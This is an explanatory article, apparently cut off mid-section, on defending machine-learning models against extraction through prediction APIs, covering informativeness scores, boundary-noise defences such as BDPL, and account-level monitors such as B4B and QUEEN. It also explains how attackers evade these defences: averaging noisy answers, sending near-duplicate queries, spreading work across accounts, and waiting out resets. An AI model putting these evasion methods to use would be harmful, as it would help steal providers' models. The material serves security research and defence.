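# Blocking highly informative queries to prevent model extraction: how informativeness is scored and what it costs legitimate users

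## What model extraction is and why some queries reveal more than others

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by sending it queries and training a second model on the answers. A provider, usually a company, trains the original model and keeps it on its own servers. Customers use a query interface to send an input, such as a photograph or a row of figures about a loan applicant, and receive the model's prediction, often for a fee per query. An attacker uses the same interface to collect training data for the second model. The provider's model is called the target and the attacker's model is called the copy (research papers also call the copy a surrogate, clone, student or substitute).

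The attack became a practical concern when Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, ran it against the prediction services of Amazon and BigML. They trained the target models in their own accounts, then recovered them through the prediction APIs. Two logistic regressions on Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries, and two decision trees on BigML took 1,150 and 4,013. Each copy agreed with its target on every input they tested. An attacker may want a copy to avoid query fees, to learn about private training data, or to find inputs that evade a spam or fraud filter. In 2026, providers of large language models face the same problem under the name "distillation", which means training one model on another's outputs.

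Some queries reveal much more about a model than others. One proposed defence is for the provider to recognise the revealing queries and withhold or degrade the answers, which would force an attacker to send many more. Its usefulness depends on how well the provider can recognise these queries and on how many ordinary customers send them too.

### What counts as a copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks several meanings of "copy" by how hard they are to achieve. The hardest is exact extraction, which reproduces the target's architecture and every one of its parameters. For most neural networks, no attacker can do this from answers alone. In a network built from ReLU units (which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero), multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing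 its outgoing weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged. Infinitely many parameter settings therefore produce the same answers. The best an attacker can achieve is functional equivalence, which means the copy gives the same output as the target on every possible input.

Most attackers settle for an inexact copy of the target model. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the target, even when that answer is wrong. Task accuracy is the share on which the copy is right. Somebody building a rival product cares about accuracy and would rather not copy the target's mistakes. Fidelity is necessary for an attacker who plans to fool the target, because an input that fools the copy should then fool the target as well.

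A copy's fidelity, or how often it agrees with the target, depends on which inputs are tested. Jagielski and colleagues tested copies of a classifier of clothing images in a setting that strongly favored the attacker, who had the target's exact training set. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of images altered to provoke errors, and 60.2% of random noise images. Reusing the target's random starting point and training order raised agreement on ordinary images only to 93.7%. Copies trained on a target's answers thus tend to match it on the kinds of inputs its users send, but less often on other inputs.

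How much a query reveals depends on what the interface returns as well as on the attacker's goal. Some interfaces return only the predicted class, called a hard label. Others return a probability for every class, or the raw scores from which the model computes those probabilities. A logistic regression model with d input features has d + 1 unknown numbers, and each probability gives the attacker one linear equation in them, so d + 1 queries are enough to recover the model. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the probabilities, their attacks still worked but needed up to 100 times more queries. The benefit of probabilities is less clear for neural networks. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) found that hard labels were enough to train an accurate copy, while probabilities mainly helped an attacker who wanted to craft inputs that fool the target.

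### The simplest case

The decision boundary of a classifier is the set of inputs at which its answer switches from one class to another. If the interface returns only hard labels, anyone who knows where the boundary runs and which class lies on each side can reproduce every answer.

A classifier might take a single number between 0 and 1 and answer "no" below a secret threshold and "yes" above it. If the threshold is 0.3, an attacker who queries 0.5 gets "yes" and learns that the threshold is below 0.5. Querying 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125 then returns "no", "yes" and "yes", which places the threshold between 0.25 and 0.3125. Each query halves the remaining interval, so after ten queries it is 1/1,024 wide, or just under 0.001.

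An attacker who queries at random needs far more queries. After n random queries, the nearest one below the secret point is on average about 1/(n + 1) away, and so is the nearest one above it. The gap known to contain the point is then about 2/(n + 1) wide, so narrowing it to 0.001 takes about 2,000 queries. Once the gap is 0.01 wide, 99 in 100 random queries fall outside it and return an answer the attacker could have predicted.

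The intuition behind the defence is that efficient queries move closer and closer to the boundary. If a cluster of queries near the boundary indicates an attacker, the provider can look for such queries and refuse to answer them. In this example, refusal would force the attacker to make about 200 times as many queries.

The intuition that queries near the boundary reveal the most depends largely on the model returning only hard labels. If the same classifier were a logistic regression that returned probabilities, queries at any two different points would be enough to calculate both its parameters, and therefore the switching point, even if neither point were near it. Jagielski and colleagues' attack on two-layer ReLU networks uses the raw scores to search along a line through the input space for points where a single hidden unit switches on or off. Those points are the informative inputs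 for this attack, and they have no particular connection with the boundary between classes. A provider that returns probabilities or raw scores and monitors only queries near the boundary can therefore miss the informative ones.

### What "informative" means

A general definition has to start from what the attacker already knows. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, give the standard one. Write θ for the unknown parameters of the target, D for the queries and answers the attacker has so far, x for the next query and y for its answer. H is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, in bits: a fair coin toss has one bit and a foregone conclusion has none. E stands for an average. The informativeness of x is then

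H(θ | D) − E_y[ H(θ | D, x, y) ],

that is, the attacker's present uncertainty about the model less the uncertainty that will remain, on average, after the answer. Information theory calls this quantity the mutual information between the answer and the model, given what the attacker already knows. It is symmetric, so the same number comes out if one works with uncertainty about the answer:

H(y | x, D) − E_θ[ H(y | x, θ) ].

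The first term measures how unsure the attacker is of the answer. The second measures how unsure the attacker would still be if they knew the model's parameters, which is the randomness of the answer itself. A deterministic model that returns hard labels has no such randomness, so the second term is zero and the informativeness of a query equals the entropy of its answer under the attacker's beliefs.

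In the interval example, the attacker initially considers every position of the switching point equally likely. A query at the midpoint of the remaining interval gives one bit of information, a query that splits the interval nine to one gives 0.47 bits, and a query outside it gives none. Locating the point to one part in 1,024 takes ten bits, and a yes-or-no answer gives at most one, so any attacker needs at least ten queries.

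The second term matters when answers are partly random, as when a language model samples its words. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which a learner that leaves out this term keeps querying the boundary or the noisiest inputs, where its uncertainty comes from noise rather than ignorance of the model. The queries worth making are those that produce "confident disagreement between possible models", a phrase from *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which applies the measure to images of galaxies.

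A query's score also depends on whether it measures information about the model's parameters or about its predictions. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) construct a case in which a learner gathers unlimited information about the parameters while learning, in the limit, nothing about predictions on the inputs that matter. They prefer to measure how much an answer reduces uncertainty about predictions on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. This seems the better measure for extraction in most cases, since an attacker who wants task accuracy gains little from the target's behaviour on inputs that no customer would send. A strange query can therefore score high on the parameter-based measure and still do the provider little harm.

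A provider cannot compute either version, because both depend on the attacker's beliefs, which rest on public data, guesses about the architecture and perhaps answers gathered through other accounts. The same query may give one person a full bit of information and another person none. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that theory cannot yet quantify the basic limits on how much of a model an attacker can extract under given constraints, so the provider also has no calculated total to measure against. Every practical score is a proxy built from what the provider can see: the query, the target's output, the account's history and other users' traffic.

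The simplest stand-in is the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest classes:

margin(x) = P(likeliest class | x) − P(second likeliest class | x).

An image that the target rates 51% "cat" and 47% "dog" has a margin of 0.04; one that it rates 98% and 1% has a margin of 0.97. A small margin suggests that the boundary is close. Dataiku's *Uncertainty-based Query Sampling* warns that papers on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, sometimes use "margin" for the boundary itself. But a query's distance from the boundary doesn't always match how much it reveals. With the switching point at 0.3, the attacker's opening query at 0.5 was far from the boundary and yielded a full bit. If the attacker has already narrowed the point to between 0.2995 and 0.3005, a query at 0.301 is almost on the boundary but yields nothing, because the answer is already known.

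### The attacker as an active learner

Researchers studied how to choose good queries long before anyone worried about model theft. In active learning, the learner picks which examples to have labelled, because labelling takes money or an expert's time. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, illustrates the gain with an artificial data set of 400 points in two overlapping clusters. A classifier reached 70% accuracy when trained on 30 randomly chosen examples, and 90% when trained on 30 chosen because the learner was uncertain about them. When the task was to tell real baseball posts from hockey posts, 30 labels gave 73% accuracy with random choice and 81% with uncertainty-based choice.

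*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) shows that every active learning algorithm that can create its own inputs and ask for their labels is also an extraction attack. The attacker sends the queries to the provider's interface instead of a human labeller, and the number of queries and the guarantee of success stay the same. Any improvement in this kind of active learning therefore also helps attackers. In the paper's experiments, an algorithm of this type used 900 hard labels to copy a linear classifier of handwritten digits, with 64 input features, almost exactly. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, the total was nine cents.

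Their attack on support vector machines chooses queries much as a margin-based defence scores them, by distance from the decision boundary. In each round the attacker generates a batch of random points, finds the one nearest the boundary of the current copy, queries the target with it and retrains the copy. The attacker has to measure this distance on the copy, whereas the provider measures it on the target. Early on, the two boundaries may lie far apart, so a query that looks well chosen to the attacker can look unremarkable to the provider. The boundaries converge as the copy improves, but by then the attacker has already copied much of the model.

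A filter that stopped every specially chosen query would still let an attacker learn from ordinary ones, so at most it forces the attacker to make as many queries as ordinary learning requires. In one dimension that means 2,000 queries instead of ten, or twenty cents instead of a tenth of a cent at Amazon's price. The gap can be proportionally just as wide for linear classifiers in more dimensions, but *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption* (2011) points out that no such gain holds for every distribution of data and every target. Blocking chosen queries does little for the provider in cases where they save the attacker few queries. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) attributes most of the reported success of extraction to data that attackers already hold. If that is right, a filter on informative queries can prevent less extraction than the reported results suggest.

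### From a score to a filter

A filter can miss an attacker, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging a query or account that belongs to a legitimate user, meaning anyone who queries the model without intending to copy it. Such a flag is a false alarm even if the score correctly identified the query as informative. This will happen often, because legitimate users often have cases near the boundary. Some of a lender's customers fall just short of the threshold for a loan, and doctors are most likely to consult a diagnostic model about scans that are hard to interpret. A better score does not remove these false alarms, because it measures what an answer reveals, not what the customer intends to do with it.

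The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate queries, accounts or time windows that the filter flags, and the detection rate is the share of extraction queries, accounts or campaigns that it flags. Both rates depend heavily on which unit is counted. If a filter flags 1% of legitimate queries, independently of one another, a customer who sends 100 queries has a 63% chance of at least one flag. A provider that suspends accounts at the first flag would therefore suspend most of its regular customers.

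When a query arrives, the defence computes a score from it, from the target's output and perhaps from the account's earlier queries. The customer gets the normal answer unless the score exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, in which case the provider refuses, delays the answer or returns a less precise one. Settles describes nearly the same rule from the learner's side, where a learner watching a stream of unlabelled examples requests labels only for those that exceed a set minimum on some measure of informativeness. Lowering the provider's threshold catches more of that learner's queries, but also more queries from everyone else.

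## Scoring a query by how close it lies to the decision boundary

A provider that wants to act on queries near the boundary needs a number for "near". The margin and the entropy are the cheapest, because they use only the probabilities that the target computes for every query anyway. With the probabilities in descending order from p₁ to p_k, the margin is p₁ − p₂, and the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_k log₂ p_k).

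A high entropy, like a small margin, suggests that the boundary is close. Either score takes a few arithmetic operations per class, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to run the model. The provider can compute both even if customers see only hard labels.

Suppose a three-class model produces (0.52, 0.45, 0.03) for one query and (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) for another. A filter that blocks queries with margins below 0.1, or with entropies above one bit, would stop only the first. Margin and entropy always rank queries in the same order when there are only two classes, but they can disagree when there are three or more, as the last two rows below show.

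| Probabilities | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.45, 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.16 |
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.57 |

The third answer has the smallest margin, so it is the closest to a boundary by that measure, and a tiny change would flip it. The fourth looks more suspicious by entropy, even though its leading class is further ahead of the runner-up. Margin is therefore the more direct guide to where the answer switches.

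A provider can also measure distance in the input space itself, as the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the answer:

dist(x) = min ‖x − x′‖ over all inputs x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where f(x) is the class that the target predicts. For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of w·x + b, the straight-line distance is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, which costs no more than the prediction. In logistic regression the margin equals tanh(|w·x + b| / 2), so margin and distance rank queries identically. Neural networks have no such formula. Their outputs can change steeply in one region and slowly in another, so two inputs with the same margin may lie at very different distances from the boundary. The provider then has to look for the boundary by running the model on altered versions of the query.

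### BDPL: random answers near the boundary

*BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) presents the Boundary Differentially Private Layer, a defence that sits between a two-class model and its customers. The layer answers every query but randomises its answers to those close to the decision boundary.

The model's owner chooses a distance Δ, and all inputs closer to the boundary than Δ make up the "boundary-sensitive zone". In the experiments, every feature ranged from −1 to 1 and Δ was at most 1/8, which is a sixteenth of a feature's range.

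The layer can't check every point within Δ of a query, so it tests whether the query is in the zone by checking 2d of them, where d is the number of features. It changes one feature at a time, raising it by Δ for one input and lowering it by Δ from its original value for another, and runs the model on each altered input. If any of these inputs gets a different class from the query, the boundary lies within Δ and the query is in the zone. If none does, the query is outside the zone, provided that distance means the sum of the absolute changes to all features (the L1 or Manhattan distance) and Δ is small enough for the nearby boundary to be almost flat. With straight-line distance, the test can miss a boundary that runs diagonally. For a model with 113 features, it could miss such a boundary unless the boundary came within about a tenth of Δ of the query.

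The test also takes a lot of computation. A query with 113 features needs 226 extra predictions, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 features, would need more than 300,000. This version of the test therefore suits only models with fairly small inputs.

Outside the zone the customer gets the true label, meaning the one the target actually predicted. Inside it, the layer returns the true label with probability

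p = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

and the opposite label otherwise. The parameter ε comes from differential privacy, a body of methods that limit what answers reveal by adding measured amounts of noise. A smaller ε means more noise. At ε = 0 the answer is a fair coin toss. At ε = 0.01, the value in the main experiments, the layer returns the true label 53.5% of the time, and at ε = 1 it does so 84% of the time. The layer stores each randomised answer and returns it again if the identical query comes back, so an attacker cannot get a fresh draw by repeating a query.

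The guarantee concerns pairs of queries. Take any two in the zone, with true labels y₁ and y₂ and returned labels A₁ and A₂. Zheng and colleagues prove that

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | A₁, A₂] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | A₁, A₂] ≤ e^ε.

To learn whether the boundary runs between two points, an attacker needs to know whether their labels differ. At ε = 0.01, the two answers shift the odds that the labels match by about 1% at most. The formula for p follows from this limit. If the true labels match, the returned labels match with probability p² + (1 − p)², the chance that the layer kept both or flipped both. If the true labels differ, the returned labels match with probability 2p(1 − p). Setting the ratio of the first probability to the second equal to e^ε and solving gives p. The proof assumes that the attacker starts with even odds on whether the true labels match.

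Zheng and colleagues prove a limit on what one pair of answers reveals, but the limit does not cover hundreds of answers combined. Their theorem therefore does not establish their conclusion that no number of queries can reveal the boundary within the zone. The layer makes an independent draw for every new query, so an attacker can send many slightly different inputs from one small spot and take the majority answer. About 540 such inputs would make the majority correct 95% of the time at ε = 0.01, and five would make it correct 97% of the time at ε = 1. Storing answers does not prevent this because the inputs all differ. The layer also answers truthfully outside the zone, so the attacker can locate the boundary to within roughly Δ without averaging.

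In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of two public data sets, one on whether mushrooms are poisonous and one on whether adults earn more than $50,000 a year. Their attacker knew the type of model and its training settings, and searched along lines through the input space for points where the label changed. Once the attacker had sent more than 5,000 queries, the defence with Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.01 lowered the copies' fidelity on inputs in the zone by up to 12%.

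Widening the zone reduced fidelity more than adding noise did. Raising Δ from 1/64 to 1/8 cut fidelity by up to 12% for logistic regression and 10% for the neural networks, whereas lowering ε from 0.64 to 0.01 cut it by at most 4%. One likely reason is that training a copy already averages over many noisy labels. Aiming the noise at the boundary also helped. Zheng and colleagues compared BDPL with a layer that flipped labels at random everywhere, tuned to give about the same overall fidelity. On the mushroom data with logistic regression, fidelity inside the zone was 5% to 7% lower with BDPL.

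They measured the effect on users as the share of returned labels that the layer did not flip. After 20,000 queries, this share was above 80% in three of the four combinations of model and data, and lower for logistic regression on the income data. However, the queries appear to be the attacker's own, so the figure does not measure the effect on ordinary customers. The layer flips 46.5% of labels inside the zone. In those three cases it flipped fewer than 20% overall, so at most 43% of the queries lay in the zone, even though the attack was designed to find the boundary. A legitimate user whose case did fall in the zone would get the wrong label almost half the time, with no warning.

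### Averaging out the noise

Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* that extraction in BDPL's own experiments could still come close to 90% when the attacker sent many queries. They attributed this to the fixed ε, which adds the same amount of noise however much the attacker has already learned.

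Their attack on a linear model with n features starts from n + 1 linearly independent queries. The attacker sends each one r times, averages the answers to cancel the noise, and solves the resulting equations for the parameters. To limit the number of queries, the attacker starts with a small r and doubles it until the averages are precise enough. For non-linear models, the attacker trains a copy on the averaged answers instead. On four public data sets with between 5 and 112 features, copies of models protected by BDPL reached a fidelity above 80%, close to the fidelity reached without any defence.

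These conditions favoured the attacker. Yan and colleagues set ε to 1, a hundred times the value in BDPL's main experiments, and do not mention the stored answers, which would have made exact repeats useless. The weakness is still real, because an attacker could send near-duplicates instead. But averaging out the noise at ε = 0.01 would take roughly a hundred times as many queries as at ε = 1.

In reply to their own attack, they proposed letting the noise grow as information leaks. A monitor compares each query and its answer with the records in the training data, using correlation, and subtracts the overlap with what the user has already asked. The running total L is an estimate of how much the user has learned, and it sets ε for the next answer:

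ε(L) = √(c(L_t − L)), with c = 9B² / (4L_t³).

Here L_t is the most leakage the owner will accept, and B is the "privacy budget", the total ε the owner will allow. The constant c makes the area under the curve equal to B. If L_t is 10 and B is 20/3, ε starts at 1, falls to 0.71 when half the permitted information has leaked and to 0.32 when nine tenths has, and ends at zero. Inside BDPL's zone, the chance of a true label at those four points would be 84%, 79%, 70% and 50%. In practice the noise grows faster than this, because the algorithm recalculates c from the remaining budget after every answer.

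With this scheme, the copies' accuracy stayed between 50% and 60%, not much better than guessing between two classes. The protected models' accuracy after 20,000 queries ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the budget and the leakage limit. The monitor somewhat underestimated extraction. On a spam classifier, it estimated 61% when the true figure was 70%, and 82% when it was 90%.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme slows extraction but doesn't stop it, and that it works less well for models with many features. They leave defending against attackers who work together through several accounts to the design of the wider service. Ordinary queries usually resemble the training data too, so a loyal customer could use up the budget just by using the service. The service would then answer that customer's borderline queries by coin toss, as it would an attacker's.

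A more recent defence makes the wrong answers consistent, so an attacker cannot average them out. Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization*, study services that predict costs from a customer's data and return the lowest-cost permitted decision, such as which videos to recommend. Ordinary classification is a special case. When the predicted costs lie within a small angle of the point where a neighbouring decision would become the best one, the service chooses at random between the candidates. It stores that choice and repeats it whenever the same set of candidates comes up, so near-duplicate queries get the same answer. With two classes, this shifts the visible boundary to one edge of this near-boundary zone, and an attacker can learn the shifted boundary precisely but not the true one.

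Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the average extra cost to users grows at most in proportion to the angle, because near a boundary the second-best decision costs little more than the best by the model's own predictions. This is somewhat reassuring for video recommendations, but less so for loans, where an applicant on the wrong side of the line loses the loan. In simulations with ten input features, attackers with 3,000 queries copied the undefended model almost perfectly. With the defence on, their error after the same number of queries was higher, though it was still falling as they sent more.

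### Whether attackers and users query where the score expects

All these defences work well only if attackers query near the boundary and legitimate users mostly do not. Zheng and colleagues assert that most normal queries lie far from the boundary but give no data on normal users. In *CITED*, Shen, Seraj and colleagues (2026) formally assume that attackers tend to query near the boundary to gain the most information, while "benign users predominantly operate in high-confidence regions".

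*CITED* concerns graph neural networks, which classify the points of a network, such as papers linked by citations. It aims to prove ownership after a theft and doesn't block queries. The owner picks points near the target model's decision boundary as a signature and later checks whether a suspect model gives matching outputs on them. The selection begins with a score that combines entropy with the gap between the two largest raw scores. As printed, however, the formula subtracts the larger raw score from the smaller, and a ReLU then turns the negative result into zero, so the score depends only on entropy.

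Shen and colleagues ran experiments on seven public graphs of citations, purchases and co-authorships. For each graph, they compared 15 copies of the target model with 15 independently trained models. In one set of tests, which used only predicted labels, a randomly chosen copy matched the signature better than a randomly chosen independent model between 76% and almost 100% of the time, depending on the graph. This is good evidence that copies inherit the target's behaviour near its decision boundary.

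Shen and colleagues say their experiments confirm the assumption about attackers, but those experiments measure the protected model's accuracy, how well the signature identifies copies, and how much each part of the signature contributes. They do not compare an attacker who queries near the boundary with one who queries elsewhere. They also do not use traffic from real users, so the assumption about legitimate users is untested too.

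Elmachtoub and colleagues compare an attacker that samples near the boundary of its current copy with one that spreads its queries evenly over the possible directions of the predicted costs. The two did about equally well with few input features, but with 15 or 20 features the even spread left a much larger error after three rounds. Both succeeded when given 3,000 queries against an undefended model with ten features. Querying near the boundary therefore saves an attacker queries, especially when the inputs have many features, but an attacker who can send enough queries can succeed without it.

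The defence also changes which strategy is best. When the service altered its answers near the boundary, the attacker who sampled closest to it was hurt most, and one who split queries equally between the two methods had the lowest error or close to it. On a data set of short-video users, boundary sampling beat a simple one-off fit when the alterations were slight, but lost accuracy faster as they grew. The assumption that attackers query near the boundary therefore becomes less reliable once a provider acts on it. These attackers still treated the altered answers as correct, and Elmachtoub and colleagues leave attackers who account for the defence to future work.

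The assumption about users is easier to check. A provider can compute the margin for each query that trusted accounts sent over a month and count how many fall below the proposed threshold. The share will vary between services and will probably be high where customers use the model mainly for borderline cases.

### Where the score fails

Even if attackers and users behaved as assumed, margin, entropy and distance would still depend only on the target model, not on what the attacker has yet to learn. Suppose the attacker's copy assigns a high probability to "dog" for an image, and the target returns "cat" with probability 0.97. Training on that answer would help correct a serious error in the copy, but the query's margin is about 0.95, so a filter that blocks low-margin queries would let it through. Such errors are most common early in an attack, when the copy is still poor.

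*DiMEx* (2026) proposes a score that depends less on the target's own uncertainty. The provider trains N smaller models, each on part of the training data, and computes the share of them that agree with the main model:

C(x) = (number of smaller models that predict the same class as the main model) / N.

A low value marks the query as suspicious. The reasoning is that an attacker tunes artificial queries to the main model's boundary, and models trained on different data will have different boundaries, especially far from the training data. This score is closer to the definition of informativeness because the smaller models represent the versions of the target that an attacker might still consider possible. But they are only a guess at the attacker's beliefs, and they too may disagree about a legitimate user's difficult case. The provider also has to run N extra models on every query.

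Boundary scores can also miss the parameter-recovery attacks on ReLU networks mentioned earlier, whose informative points need not lie near a class boundary.

Margin and entropy also depend on the model's probabilities, which may not be well calibrated. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 0.8, for example, but many networks are more confident than they should be. If a two-class model's raw scores differ by 1, the margin is 0.46. Doubling all the raw scores raises it to 0.76 without moving the boundary or changing any labels. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the query before the doubling but not after. The provider can avoid this problem by setting the threshold from its own traffic, for example at the lowest 1% of margins. That doesn't help when a network is overconfident about some inputs and not others. An artificial query unlike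 anything in the training data may get a probability close to 1, and a filter based on margin or entropy will then treat it as one of the safest queries.

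## Scoring an account by how much its answers have revealed so far

An attacker can copy a model without sending any query that looks revealing. In the earlier example of a secret threshold, a filter that blocked every query expected to reveal more than 0.1 bits would stop an attacker from querying midpoints, but the attacker could instead query points that split the remaining interval 99 to 1. Each of these queries reveals only 0.08 bits on average and passes the filter, but 125 of them reveal, on average, about as much as ten midpoint queries.

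Information theory has a rule for adding up such small amounts. If y₁ to y_n are the answers an account has received and θ is the target's unknown parameters, then

I(θ; y₁, …, y_n) = I(θ; y₁) + I(θ; y₂ | y₁) + … + I(θ; y_n | y₁, …, y_{n−1}),

where I is the mutual information and the bar means "given". Each answer counts only for what it adds to the earlier ones. If a deterministic model answers the same query twice, the second answer adds nothing. A provider that keeps a running total for each account therefore has to subtract whatever the account already knew, as Yan and colleagues do in the leakage total that sets their noise.

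### A heavy customer and a slow attacker

Suppose an image-recognition service divides the space of possible images into 1,000 cells, with similar images in the same cell. A crude score for an account is the number of different cells it has queried so far. A retailer sends 5,000 photographs of its own stock each day, and they all fall into the same 120 cells. An attacker sends 50 images a day, drawn at random from all 1,000 cells.

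| End of day | Retailer's queries | Retailer's total | Attacker's queries | Attacker's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 120 | 50 | 49 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 120 | 150 | 139 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 120 | 500 | 394 |
| 30 | 150,000 | 120 | 1,500 | 777 |

A limit of 10,000 queries would block the retailer on the third day and never block the attacker during the month, whereas a limit of 300 cells would block the attacker on about the eighth day and never affect the retailer.

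Adding up per-query scores without allowing for repetition fails in much the same way as counting queries. If the retailer's photographs average a score of 0.02 and the attacker's images average 0.5, the retailer's total grows by 100 a day and the attacker's by 25.

Counting cells also produces errors. A picture agency with images of everything would look just like the attacker. An attacker who wanted to copy the model only for shop products could stay within the retailer's 120 cells, and a patient one could wait for the provider to reset the totals.

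### Training a tree on each customer's answers

Researchers developed the main methods for keeping such totals between 2017 and 2024, and tested them on decision trees and fairly small image models. The figures from those tests may not apply to the much larger models that providers serve in 2026.

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) proposed a monitor that trains a decision tree on each customer's queries and answers. A decision tree classifies an input by a series of tests, such as whether income exceeds a certain figure, and each path through the tests ends in a "leaf" that gives the class. The monitor has no access to any copy the customer has made, so it uses its own tree to estimate what the customer could have built.

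To grade the tree, the monitor runs it on a validation set S, a sample of labelled examples that the model's owner supplies. The tree T sorts the examples into its leaves, and the monitor calculates how much this reduces the uncertainty about their classes:

IG(S, T) = H(S) − Σ (|S_ℓ| / |S|) · H(S_ℓ), summed over the leaves ℓ.

Here H is entropy and S_ℓ is the part of the validation set that lands in leaf ℓ. The "extraction status" compares the customer's tree with the target, which is also a decision tree:

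extraction status = 100 × IG(S, customer's tree) / IG(S, target).

For example, if 100 loan applications are half approved and half refused, H(S) is one bit. The customer's tree puts 60 of them in one leaf (45 approved, 15 refused) and 40 in another (5 approved, 35 refused). The two leaves have entropies of 0.81 and 0.54 bits, which average 0.70 when weighted by size, so the tree's information gain is 0.30 bits. If the target's gain is 0.80 bits, the extraction status is 37%. The monitor sends a warning once the status exceeds a limit the owner chose.

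Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitor on decision trees hosted by BigML, including ones that predicted how people like their steak and whether Gmail marks a message as important. Some simulated attackers sent random queries, while others used an algorithm by Tramèr and colleagues that works out the target's rules one leaf at a time. Against that algorithm, the monitor's early readings were higher than the accuracy of the attacker's copy, because the algorithm leaves much of the information in the answers unused, while the monitor's tree is trained on all of them. Overestimating seems reasonable here, since the attacker could later train a better copy on the same answers.

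Yan and colleagues objected that a decision tree is a poor stand-in for a complex target, and tested the tree-based monitor on a spam classifier that used logistic regression. When the attacker's copy agreed with the target on 70% of test messages, the monitor's reading was 29%. At 90% agreement the reading was 60%, so an owner who had set the limit at 60% would have received the warning when the copy was nearly finished. The monitor that Yan and colleagues designed came much closer at both points. They were testing a rival to their own design, but the tree's low readings are plausible because logistic regression draws one slanting boundary across all the features, while a tree usually tests one feature at a time and has to approximate the slant with many small steps.

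Their other objection is that the method assumes legitimate queries resemble the training data. A hospital whose patients are much older than those in the training data would break this assumption, and the monitor's reading for its account would be a poor guide to how much the answers had revealed. But false alarms may be more common where the assumption holds. Kesarwani and colleagues drew the validation set from the training data, so a customer who sends typical cases gives the monitor's tree the best training examples. That customer's status could rise faster than that of an attacker who sends random inputs. Kesarwani and colleagues did not test the method on legitimate users, so the false-alarm rate per account is unknown.

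### Measuring how much of the space an account has covered

Kesarwani and colleagues' second method trains no tree. For every leaf of the target and every feature, the monitor stores the smallest and largest values the customer has sent. These ranges form a box inside the leaf. If a leaf covers incomes from 0 to 100 and ages from 20 to 60, and the customer's queries there range over incomes from 20 to 80 and ages from 30 to 50, the box fills 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the leaf. The target gives the same class everywhere in a leaf, so the customer now knows the answer for every input in the box. The monitor adds up the boxes by class:

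extraction status = Σ p_i × (volume of the customer's boxes in class i) / (total volume of class i),

where p_i is the share of the training data in class i. A repeated query changes nothing, because it falls inside an existing box, and the stored summary never grows beyond two numbers per leaf and feature.

In one test of this method, ten attackers each sent 1,000 queries. The monitor's reading was 28% for the attacker who had learned most, and 69% when it pooled the queries of five attackers. But volume is an awkward measure when there are many features, because a customer who has covered 90% of the range of each of 12 features has covered only 28% of the volume. The method also needs numerical features and a model with leaves, so it does not apply to neural networks.

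Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, adapted the idea to encoders, which are neural networks that turn an image into a long list of numbers called a representation. Customers use the representations to train small classifiers of their own. The defence sorts the representations into 4,096 buckets, with similar ones usually in the same bucket, and records the share c that each account has filled. It then adds random noise to the account's next representations, with standard deviation

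σ = λ · (e^(ln(α/λ) · c/β) − 1).

With the paper's settings (λ = 10⁻⁶, α = 1, β = 0.8), the noise is 0.0002 when an account has filled 30% of the buckets, 0.03 at 60% and 1 at 80%. At a noise level of about 0.5, classifiers trained on the representations did no better than guessing.

Customers with a single task, such as recognising house numbers or items of clothing, had filled less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries. An attacker who sent pictures from ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, filled 80% after about 100,000. The defence lowered legitimate users' accuracy by less than one percentage point. Dubiński and colleagues tested the copies on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would score 10%. A copy made with 100,000 queries scored 68% without the defence and 12% with it. With the defence on, a copy made with 50,000 queries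 did better, at 36%, because the defence added more noise as the queries continued.

These results support the point of the retailer example, that coverage can distinguish accounts that look alike by query count. But every legitimate user in the test had one narrow task. Dubiński and colleagues set the severe penalty at 80% of the buckets to leave room for broader tasks, and a customer who needed more would still get the same noise as an attacker.

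### QUEEN: altering answers once a class is too well covered

QUEEN, short for "query unlearning", keeps a separate total for each class that the target can predict. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, place every query on a two-dimensional map of the target's internal features, where training examples of the same class form a cluster. A query's sensitivity depends on its distance from the centre of its predicted class:

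s(x) = ½ · erfc((dist − d̄) / d̄),

where dist is that distance, d̄ is the average distance of the class's training examples from the centre, and erfc is a standard function that falls smoothly from 2 to 0. A query at the centre scores 0.92, one at the average distance scores 0.5, and one twice as far out scores 0.08.

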